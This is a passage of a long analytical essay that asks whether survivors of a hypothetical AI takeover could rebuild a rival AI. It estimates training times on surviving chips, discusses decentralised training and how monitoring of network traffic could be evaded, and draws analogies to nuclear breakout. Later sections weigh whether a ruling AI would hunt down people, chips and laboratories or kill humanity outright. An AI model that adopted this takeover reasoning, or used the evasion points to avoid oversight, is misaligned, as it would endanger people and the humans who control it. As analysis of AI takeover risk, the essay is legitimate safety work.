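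The speed is good for a single chip. A GH200, which combines an H100-class accelerator with a fast link to ordinary memory, sustained more than 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s on a model with 32 billion weights, about a quarter of an H100's top speed. An RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, reached 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s on a model with 14 billion weights, or 341 tokens a second. But fitting a model on one chip doesn't reduce the arithmetic needed to train it. Even at the GH200's speed, training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 75 years.

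Yuan and colleagues intend the method for fine-tuning, which needs far less text. They trained an existing model with 14 billion weights on about 276,000 maths problems and raised its score on similar problems from 38% to 93%. The method could help survivors improve a stored model. Fully training Kimi K2.5 would normally fill the memory of about 200 H100s. At the method's 12 bytes per weight, it would fit into the ordinary memory of six servers with 2 terabytes each. Someone would first have to extend the method to several machines, which Yuan and colleagues leave for later work.

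### How far it could grow

Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while that of the leading companies' runs grew 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. To stay on trend, the largest internet run would have to reach about 10^25 FLOP by March 2027.

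Epoch AI thinks the technology could handle training runs as large as the leading companies' but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project to date, Folding@home, simulates the movements of proteins on people's own computers. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the top speed of about 2,400 H100s. In 100 days that would provide 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion worth of equipment. Bitcoin's machines can't train an AI, but the same money would buy an AI data centre big enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These examples suggest that today's decentralised training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

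Companies can also link their own data centres with dedicated cables, which takes much less ingenuity than training with volunteers over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats the two as separate developments. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Survivors could do something similar only if they still held several data centres and the cables between them. Otherwise they would be limited to the working chips they could connect, and they couldn't expect volunteers or investors to add more.

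### Damaged and watched networks

Every run described here needed a working internet and somebody's servers. Covenant-72B's sites exchanged their summaries through storage run by the American company Cloudflare, and a blockchain recorded who had contributed. Pluralis ran the server that admitted each machine to its run, and its own machines always handled the first and last stages of the model. A group whose members trust one another could do without the blockchain, which exists mainly to reward strangers and catch cheats. The group would still need a reliable place to exchange files.

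Slow links hurt some methods more than others. In Avraham and colleagues' tests, averaging worked well enough at 200 megabits a second but failed more often at 100 and 50. Their smaller experiments suggest that training suffers only when fewer than about 85% of the machines complete the averaging, and that it recovers once the failing machines are removed. When many machines left the real run at once, the model's error rose but returned to normal within a few thousand steps.

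A long break in the network does more damage. In Douillard and colleagues' system, a site that returns after a long absence copies the current model from another site, so any training it did alone is lost. If the network split in two, each half could keep training on its own chips, but nobody has shown that two large models can be merged after months of separate training.

An incumbent that controlled the network could also monitor its traffic. Barnett, writing about governments that want to enforce limits on training, suggests that internet providers could look for data-transfer patterns typical of distributed training runs, although skilled opponents might defeat this. The incumbent could cut a suspicious connection without being sure what it was carrying. Spreading chips over many sites makes each one smaller and less conspicuous, but it adds months of regular traffic between them.

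Barnett also suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored group of chips may have. That would work well against DiLoCo, where every site has to hold the whole model, but less well against a method like the one used to train Pluralis-8B, where each machine needs to hold only a fraction of the model.

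## How long would training take on different amounts of surviving hardware?

Two servers with 16 H100s between them could do a training run of 10^22 FLOP in two weeks. Repeating Grok 4's training run on the same machines would take almost 2,000 years. Both figures come from one division:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × top speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips actually reach. At 50%, the two-week figure works out as

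10^22 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 14 days

The table shows the same calculation for four stocks of chips, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The gaming card is rated at 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the figure *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives for Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti.

| Hardware | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
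| One gaming card | 29 days | 8 years | 790 years | 400,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 4 years | 1,980 years |
| 1,500 H100s | 2 minutes | 3.7 hours | 15 days | 21 years |
| 150,000 H100s | 1 second | 2 minutes | 3.7 hours | 77 days |

The smallest target is a little more than double the compute used for the experiments reported in the Transformer paper, and 10^22 is about five times the compute used to train GPT-2. Carlsmith's central estimate puts 32 years of a human brain's activity at 10^24. The largest target is the compute used to train Grok 4.

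An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but some training steps need more precise numbers, so 8-bit training would cut every entry by a bit less than half.

Some of the longer runs would not fit in the hardware's memory, even if the group had time for them. At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10^24 FLOP trains a model with about 91 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, that model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, and sixteen H100s have 1.3 terabytes. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP trains a model with 2 trillion weights, which needs 33 terabytes, so the group would have to keep most of it in ordinary memory and accept a slower run. A model for 10^22 FLOP needs about 146 gigabytes, while the gaming card has 12 gigabytes.

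### How fast real runs go

Fifty per cent utilization is good but achievable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Meta got 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on a much larger cluster. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports only about 20% for an academic project that trained Turkish legal models on a supercomputer in Barcelona. Survivors may well resemble that project more than Meta.

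Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, gives a rare chance to check the formula against a large run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model uses 23.4 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

6 × 2.34 × 10^10 × 2.38 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Reflection used 6,144 chips, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The run took 21.9 days, while the formula gives less than six at 50% utilisation. The chips averaged 18% of their top speed while they were working, and only 77% of the time went into training steps that counted. Multiplying the two gives a utilisation of about 14%, at which the formula gives 20 days.

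If survivors did as badly, every time in the table would be almost four times as long, and 16 H100s would need about 14 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They'd probably do better, because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model spread over thousands of chips, and both tend to lower utilisation. Two servers in one room would spend less time waiting for each other, but chips scattered over several towns would spend more.

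### A moving target

Grok 4 is only a rough guide to the best models of 2026, some of which used more training compute and some less. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate that training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 calculations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. It cites *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief scientist published in December.

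At 10^26 FLOP, training on 1,500 H100s would take about four years instead of 21, well within the chips' working life. Sixteen H100s would still need 400 years. Anthropic's strongest models may be exceptions, though. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that an equally good model would take 10^26 with methods found since then. This would help survivors only if they knew those methods, which Anthropic hasn't published.

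### Waiting for better methods

Nobody would start a training run of 1,980 years, because a group that spent the first few years improving its methods would finish far sooner. Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out this trade-off in 1999 for computers that double in speed every 18 months. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed that anyone facing a calculation of more than 26 months should go to the beach first and buy a faster computer later. (A footnote says that the paper took two days to write.)

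For survivors the hardware doesn't improve, but the methods might. Suppose the computing needed for a given model falls by a factor *g* each year. Write *C* for the FLOP needed today and *R* for the FLOP the group's chips perform in a year, so that *C*/*R* is today's training time in years. A group that waits *t* years and then trains will finish after

*t* + (*C*/*R*) / *g*^*t* years

Waiting an extra month pays as long as it takes more than a month off the training. The gain shrinks as the training gets shorter, and it runs out when the remaining training time is 1/ln *g* years. That is 11 months for *g* = 3 and 3.8 years for *g* = 1.3, however many chips the group has. If today's training time is already shorter than that, the group should start at once. Otherwise the best total is

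(1 + ln(*C*/*R* × ln *g*)) / ln *g* years

Here are the results for a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today:

| Yearly fall in computing needed (*g*) | Length of the final run | Best total, 16 H100s | Best total, 1,500 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 months | 4 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 11 months | 8 years | 4 years |
| 1.57 | 2.2 years | 17 years | 7 years |
| 1.3 | 3.8 years | 28 years | 10 years |
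| 1.05 | 20 years | 114 years | 21 years |

The estimate of eight years on two servers is alarming, but it deserves some suspicion. The same formula gives less than 13 years for a single gaming card, which would take 400,000 years if it started today. The formula assumes steady exponential progress, so having 200 times less hardware delays a group only by the time it takes methods to improve 200-fold, which is just under five years at *g* = 3. But the gaming card's final run would then use only about 10^21 FLOP, half of what GPT-2 took, and there is no evidence that anyone can train a model like Grok 4 with so little. For the 16 H100s, the requirement would have to fall to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is within the range of estimates for a brain's lifetime of learning, so it may be possible in principle, but it is 2,200 times less than xAI used.

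Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI companies, which can also wait for better chips and bigger budgets. They found that if only chips and methods improve, no run should last longer than about 1.2 years. Epoch AI later lowered this limit to 8.6 months, using yearly gains of threefold from methods and 1.35-fold from hardware.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that past training runs mostly stayed within these limits, but that the data don't support the model's account of how developers choose a run's length. Survivors can still use the model's arithmetic to plan if they know *g*.

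### Why nobody knows *g* for an isolated group

The astronomers could stop work and wait because Intel was still improving its chips. Survivors would have nobody doing this for them. If they stop working, *g* is 1, and their chips age while nothing improves. They would have to make every improvement themselves, on the hardware they were saving for the final run.

The rates in the upper rows of the table come from a whole industry, and even those are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 6 around its central value of 3, and Sevilla and colleagues call the rate of progress in methods the biggest uncertainty in their model. For fifty isolated researchers, the earlier estimate was 0.5 to 5% a year. The 16 H100s need 114 years at 5% and about 660 years at 0.5%.

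It also isn't safe to assume that *g* stays constant. *Simulations* makes this point about computer speeds: the 2012 paper warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. For survivors the trouble could start much sooner. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, as in the earlier example of a group that never grows, efficiency rises along a straight line instead of an exponential curve:

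total = *t* + (*C*/*R*) / (1 + *kt*)

where *k* is the starting pace. If the group starts at the pace that *g* = 3 implies (*k* = 1.1), the best total for 16 H100s rises from 8 years to 84. Starting at the pace of *g* = 1.3, it rises from 28 years to 170. That is a large change from an assumption that nobody can check in advance, and the slower curve seems the more realistic one for a small group.

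A big discovery would instead shorten the wait. If, in the second year, somebody found a method as efficient as the brain's, the group could start training then. Smooth formulas like these can describe steady refinement, but they can't represent the sort of breakthrough an incumbent might fear most.

### What the formulas leave out

Experiments come before a long training run, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, describes them as essential. Epoch AI points out that published figures for training computation normally cover only the final run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was heading for $9 billion in 2025. A group that put all its chips into training at once would have none left for experiments.

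A group that waits can use its chips for experiments in the meantime. In the plan for *g* = 3, it uses the 16 H100s for seven years of research and 11 months of final training, close to the nine-to-one split estimated for OpenAI. The research uses about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the reported experiments behind all 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued. The hardware might therefore just about be enough, although those papers leave out most of the failed experiments. It's much less clear that a few dozen people could use it to find a 2,200-fold saving in training compute.

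Training also continues after the main run. For Beam, Reflection used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. If all the chips were busy throughout, that is more than twice as many chip-days as the 21.9-day main run. DeepSeek had used only about 5% more compute to turn V3 into R1, so survivors copying the methods of 2026 should expect to need far more than the older models suggest.

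At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP also needs 41 trillion tokens of training data, or roughly 160 terabytes of text. That fits on nine or ten tape cartridges, but someone must have collected and cleaned it beforehand. Generating the text with Kimi K2.5 instead would take 52 years on 16 H100s. Better methods might reduce the amount of text needed as well as the arithmetic, but how fast one falls doesn't tell us how fast the other would.

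Breakdowns are less of a problem for a small group than for a big one. Beam's main run had to recover from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. The typical restart cost around an hour, mostly because the chips took a long time to get back to full speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before they did. At the same rate per chip, 16 H100s would be interrupted four or five times a year. (Power cuts don't follow this pattern, since one cut can stop everything at once.)

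A run that goes wrong without stopping is worse than one that stops. Sevilla and colleagues mention bugs that force developers to throw away half-finished runs. A company that loses three weeks this way can try again, but a group that discovers a mistake in the fourth year of a four-year run may not have enough working chips left to try again. If half of these four-year runs failed, and the group noticed only at the end, success would take two attempts on average, or eight years.

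Chips would fail and staff would age during a long project. If 6% of the chips fail each year, the total time for 16 H100s rises by about five months at *g* = 3. At *g* = 1.3 it rises from 28 years to about 35, and the group would begin its final run with two or three working chips. At *g* = 1.05 the chips would fail faster than the methods improved, so waiting would make things worse. An engineer who was 35 at the start of a 28-year project would be 63 at the end, so the group would have to train successors who had never worked at an AI company.

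### Which input changes the answer most

For the group with 16 H100s, *g* affects the length of the plan far more than any other assumption. A target ten times larger adds two years to the eight-year plan, and running the chips at Beam's effective speed adds a little over one. Lowering *g* from 3 to 1.3 adds 20 years, and lowering it to 1.05 adds more than a century. *g* has such a large effect because the group spends nearly all of the plan waiting for methods to improve.

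A group with 150,000 H100s could match Grok 4 in 77 days. *g* hardly matters at this scale, because waiting would help only if the computing needed fell more than a hundredfold a year. Training time depends mainly on the target: 10^28 FLOP would take about four years, and 10^30 more than 400. If 1,000 H100s need 1.6 megawatts, the group would need about 240 megawatts, so it would have to still control a large data centre and the power stations that supply it.

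## What does nuclear breakout time teach about rebuilding AI?

Governments have spent decades estimating how quickly a country without nuclear weapons could build one. Nuclear latency is a country's ability to build a bomb, whether or not it wants to. Breakout time is how long the country would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to produce enough fissile material for the first one. Survivors of an AI takeover would be in a similar position if they had the means to build a rival AI but hadn't yet built it. The nuclear record offers some evidence about how long rebuilding takes and how those in power respond when they fear it.

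### From centrifuges to a date

Bomb designers want uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Making that much at 90% from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. Any uranium that a country has already partly enriched saves some of this work, so

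breakout time = (work for one bomb − work already done) ÷ (centrifuges × yearly work of each)

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers aimed to keep this figure at a year or more. Iran could enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges and keep 300 kg of uranium gas at 3.67%, a grade suitable for power stations. If each centrifuge does 0.9 units a year and the stockpile represents 900 units,

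(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and later enriched uranium to 60%. Uranium at 60% is much closer to bomb material than it sounds. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains one kilogram of uranium-235. Enriching it to 60% removes all but 1.7 kg of the total, and reaching 90% removes only about another half a kilogram. For one bomb, this last step takes about 60 units, which the same 5,060 centrifuges could do in five days.

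The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (September 2023) reported an analysis that estimated Iran's breakout time at 12 days and said it could have enough uranium for ten bombs in as little as four months. Despite the headline, Iran would have had only the uranium for a weapon after 12 days. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies thought in early 2025 that Iran needed three to six months to make the uranium and build a bomb.

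After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, the agencies raised their estimate to between nine months and a year. A second war began in February 2026, but the estimate had not changed by May. The attacks in that war had focused mostly on conventional military targets, and Iran probably still had its uranium in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

The bombing also made Iran's programme much harder to monitor. Before June 2025, inspectors regularly visited the main plants and reported no diversion of uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites since. The IAEA can't confirm the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026, the agency didn't know exactly where a newer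 plant at Isfahan was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

So the attack added about six months to the estimate and made it less reliable. An incumbent AI that bombed data centres could likewise lose track of any chips that people had carried away beforehand, though it would probably search better than the IAEA, which needs Iran's permission to enter a building.

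### Countries that stopped short

*Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists every known plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The dataset covers 1939 to 2012 and has 253 entries, some of them only laboratories, in just over 30 countries. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so about two-thirds of the countries with a possible route to bomb material did not build them, whether because of alliances, treaties, cost or lack of interest.

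That record would not reassure an incumbent AI much, because survivors of a hostile takeover would have a stronger motive than Belgium or Brazil had, and one determined group might be enough. Still, Soares's argument needs an estimate of what people will try to build, separate from the estimate of what they could build.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought "having the bomb" was a matter of timing. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he proposed describing a country by how many weapons it could produce by which date. If every country gave up its bombs, he argued, each would still have the experts and laboratories, and probably some hidden material, since enough plutonium for a bomb fits in a refrigerator's freezer compartment. If war seemed likely, each would expect the others to start rebuilding and would hurry to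 finish first. The winner could use its first few bombs on its enemies' laboratories, or threaten to do so unless they let in teams to find and destroy what was left. Schelling expected "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and an overwhelming urge to strike first.

The writer Jonathan Schell had earlier seen the same readiness as a source of safety. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, he argued that countries could give up their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. A country that cheated would gain little, because its rivals would soon rearm too. He later wrote in *The Power of Abolition* (Schell) that nobody can entirely erase this latent ability, and that if a country like Russia broke an abolition treaty, the others could stop it only by rearming. Schelling agreed that deterrence might take this form but doubted whether it would survive a major war, when a lead of a few weeks could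 decide the outcome.

Schell's idea depends on the countries being roughly equal and able to retaliate in kind. Survivors who need years to build a rival can't threaten an AI that already rules, so their readiness would give it a reason to strike and little reason to hold back. Schelling's analysis fits their situation better. He lists people, laboratories and hidden material as the things a frightened government would hunt for, and a ruling AI would look for much the same things.

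But governments in this position have chosen narrower measures than killing everyone. The United States had the only nuclear bombs from 1945 to 1949, expected the Soviet Union to build its own eventually, and did not attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. Moral and political limits explain part of this restraint, and an indifferent AI might have neither. The other reason is that a bomb programme depends on a few plants and specialists, so an attacker can badly damage it without harming most of the population.

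### Could people forget how to build a bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designing a bomb depends on such skill and nobody designs one for two generations, the skill could die with the people who had it. Their successors would have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

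Their evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), starts with the first bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Physicists understood the basic idea well by early 1943, but Los Alamos ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the trouble was practical, such as learning how to cast uranium and shape explosives. The laboratory also had to abandon one bomb design after finding that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had tested.

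If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker. They weren't:

| Country | Start | First test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | a spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | none known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | a few papers that Soviet advisers left behind |

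The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the bomb the Americans dropped on Nagasaki. The leader of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. He said the spy's documents had not substantially reduced the number of experiments needed. Britain planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people but had more than 5,000 by 1952, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Its team couldn't cast explosives in exactly the right shape, so it filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

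Iraq's nuclear program tested whether modern equipment could replace experience. From the 1970s Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs, and collected the published science. By 1991 it had still not produced enough uranium for a bomb or settled on a practical design. One inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if the planned weapon fell off a desk. Iraq's main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although the Israeli bombing had also forced it to use a harder method of obtaining bomb material.

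MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models could not replace judgement. Many had a motive to say this because they wanted nuclear tests to continue, but they could also cite evidence from an earlier pause. When the United States stopped testing in 1958, its designers came to trust their calculations more. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Survivors who can do only one full-sized training run would have to trust small tests much as the designers trusted their calculations.

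A serious weakness of the historical comparison is that nobody can tell how long designing the weapon would have taken alone, because nearly every programme in it also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, usually a much larger job. Most later programmes also had less money and urgency than the American one. The longer times therefore show that a programme with a good description still needed a large organisation, but they don't prove that copying was as hard as inventing.

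MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that several other things could make reinvention easier. People would know that a bomb is possible and which approaches work, so they could skip some dead ends. They could also learn related skills from nuclear power stations and from the makers of armour-piercing shells. A group that already had fissile material might manage with a crude device. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that it could use plastic explosive moulded by hand around kitchen mixing bowls. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, dismissed the idea of a garage bomb. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, and nobody is known to have tried to build such a device.

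David Albright, a former nuclear inspector quoted in Arab News, thinks the killing of scientists has made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Knowledge "can't be bombed", he says, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

### Chips as uranium, weights as blueprints

For a group trying to build a rival AI, chips are the closest thing to fissile material, because they are scarce and very hard to make. Research papers and stored weights correspond to bomb designs, and chip monitoring would correspond to IAEA inspections. The training times worked out earlier are breakout times in the narrow sense. They cover the main training run but leave out the experiments before it and the further training after it, much as Iran's 12-day estimate left out the time needed to build the bomb itself.

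Breakout time also determines how often inspectors need to look. With 150,000 H100s, survivors could match Grok 4 in 77 days, so a yearly inspection could come too late. With 16 H100s and no better methods, they would need almost 2,000 years, so inspectors could miss them many times and still find them before they finished. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly argue that if lost skills add years to a bomb project, intelligence agencies have more time to notice it.

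Iraq's experience suggests that beginners with a warehouse of H100s might be far less dangerous than their hardware implies. But unwritten skill is probably a smaller obstacle in AI, because any suitable machine can run a training program, while a technician with a diagram of a bomb still has to learn how to pour molten plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves use a computer program as an example of something much easier to copy than to write. Practice is also quicker in AI. Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of tests, while someone learning to train small models can finish a run in minutes and ask a stored model what went wrong.

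Stored weights also resemble Iran's 60% uranium, because somebody has already done most of the training or enrichment. Unlike uranium, though, weights can be copied. If Iran moved half of its 440 kg to another tunnel, it would still have 440 kg in total, and the IAEA would know how much to look for. A group that gives away a copy of Kimi K2.5 keeps the original, and nobody knows how many copies exist.

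The amount of material is a further difference. Clever designers can make a bomb with less than 25 kg of uranium-235, but the minimum doesn't fall year after year. The computing needed for a given AI does. On the other hand, chips wear out within decades, while uranium-235 takes 700 million years to lose half its atoms. Combining the two gives a rough idea of what a hidden stock of chips could do after ten years, compared with today. It uses the Llama 3 failure rate with salvage, which leaves 52% of the chips:

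methods improve 1.57-fold a year: 1.57^10 × 0.52 ≈ 47 times as much

methods improve 5% a year: 1.05^10 × 0.52 ≈ 0.85 times as much

The higher rate was measured for small training runs while a whole industry was working on them, and the lower one is the optimistic estimate for 50 isolated researchers. An incumbent would have to search for ever smaller stocks if the industry survived, but if the incumbent had destroyed the industry, a stock it could safely ignore at first would probably stay safe to ignore unless somebody made a breakthrough.

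Inspectors also have far fewer things to check in the nuclear case. Fuhrmann and Tkach found only 253 plants in more than 70 years, whereas there may be 100 million working gaming cards. Enrichment has civilian uses, since power stations need fuel, but an inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 3.67% or 60%, and 60% has few peaceful uses. A graphics card looks the same whether its owner plans to play games or train an AI.

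Finally, breakout time is useful because a bomb's power is predictable, which makes 25 kg a reasonable finishing line. Before the first test, physicists had calculated that a bomb could be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical explosive, and the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. Nobody can set a fixed finishing line for a rival AI, because how capable it has to be depends on how strong the incumbent AI has become. Survivors might match Grok 4 on schedule and still have nothing that could hurt the incumbent.

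## Would a rebuilt AI threaten one that already rules?

A model strong enough to take over the world when the incumbent did could be harmless to it a few years later. The incumbent would spend those years adding chips and factories and improving its own methods, so the longer survivors took, the stronger their model would need to be. How much stronger depends largely on how quickly an economy run by machines can grow.

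Damon Binder estimates this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using US government data on what each industry buys from every other. If robots and chips did all the work and production methods stayed the same, physical output could double about once a year. With cheaper, short-lived equipment and the best production methods since 1947, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. The table applies these rates to some of the rebuilding times worked out earlier.

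| Survivors' project to match Grok 4 | Time needed | Incumbent's growth, doubling yearly | Incumbent's growth, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 H100s | 77 days | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1,500 H100s, methods improving 3-fold a year | 4 years | 16 times | 256 times |
| 16 H100s, methods improving 3-fold a year | 8 years | 256 times | 66,000 times |
| 16 H100s, methods improving 1.3-fold a year | 28 years | 270 million times | more than the sun could power |

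The gap would also be large from the start. An incumbent with half the world's chips in autumn 2026 would have 20 million H100-equivalents, more than a million times as many as the group with 16.

A bigger economy might also grow faster than a small one, because more output pays for more robots and more research. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) represents this with

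*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size. If *k* is 0.1, an economy of size 1 grows tenfold in nine years, while one of size 0.01 grows by less than 1%. The larger economy goes from 100 times the size of the smaller one to almost 1,000 times.

Forethought doubts this argument mainly because countries that fall behind can copy the leader. Survivors might capture one of the incumbent's robots and take it apart, but the incumbent wouldn't have to sell them anything or publish its methods. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader adds that leaks and spying happen at human speed, which is too slow if the leader is progressing 100 times faster than normal.

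Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the think tank RAND, simulated a leader and a follower under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up by copying, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The follower's countermeasures worked much better while the gap was small, and did little once the leader's AI was rapidly improving itself. Sytsma's follower is a whole economy with its own factories, so survivors would start from a much worse position.

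### What a latecomer would need

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes how AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity. The computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property, and use a hidden base to develop weapons or break into other people's computers.

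A rival would struggle to repeat this against an AI that already rules. Most of the steps need a working human economy, with servers to rent and markets to trade in. Survivors probably couldn't run many copies either. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies depend on an enormous training run, while the final run in the eight-year plan for 16 H100s is only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for a human-level mind, that much computing would run about six copies for a year. Language models can need less computing, but even the 500 copies of Kimi K2.5 that might fit on those chips would be a tiny workforce.

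The rival's best chance might be to steal hardware instead of building it. If it broke into the incumbent's computers, it could run copies of itself on chips the incumbent had spent years accumulating. Attack could be easier than defence, since an intruder needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The incumbent would have had years to look for flaws, with far more computing power than the rival, but it would also have far more machines to protect.

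A new superintelligence might need to hide only briefly. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AI to go from human-level to superintelligent in under six months. That forecast assumes the AI industry's computing power, so progress on a few servers would presumably be slower. The ruling AI would also have already improved rapidly, and the rival would have to catch up with it.

### Christiano's reply to Soares

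Paul Christiano replies, in the comments on the same post, that an AI would gain very little by killing people. He thinks a takeover could well kill billions, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Killing them might also be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI, but he calls this benefit "a rounding error" for a very powerful one. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

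Christiano concludes that even a tiny preference by an AI for keeping people alive or killing them would matter more than the resources at stake. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most human societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

Christiano doesn't derive either figure, and whether they are plausible depends on how large the incumbent's economy is. A trillionth of today's economy is about $100 a year, which wouldn't pay for a guard on one building. A trillionth of the sun's output is about 4 × 10^14 watts, some 20 times as much power as humanity uses now. Christiano's claim is therefore plausible for an AI that has enclosed the sun, but hard to believe for one that has just seized the Earth. If output doubled every year, growing from the Earth's economy to the sun's full output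 would take about 44 years, and until then the AI couldn't use those later resources for security, even if it expected to own galaxies eventually.

His figures can go into the earlier inequality, *p* × *L* > *c*. If the remaining risk is one in a billion and a rival would take a hundredth of everything from the incumbent, the expected loss is 10^−11 of everything. In the earlier example, killing everyone would use up a billionth of everything, or 10^−9, which is a hundred times more than it would save. But an incumbent that places no value on people would still gain by killing them if it could do so using less than 10^−11 of everything.

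The completely indifferent AI that Soares has in mind would have no reason to spare people just because doing so used few resources. Yudkowsky makes this point about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth in a shell around the sun would give up about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sun's energy, which Yudkowsky compares to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.

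If the ruling AI could eventually reach ten billion galaxies, even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all would mean losing ten galaxies on average. Soares applies similar reasoning to speed, arguing that burning the biosphere for energy might let an AI's probes get to a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

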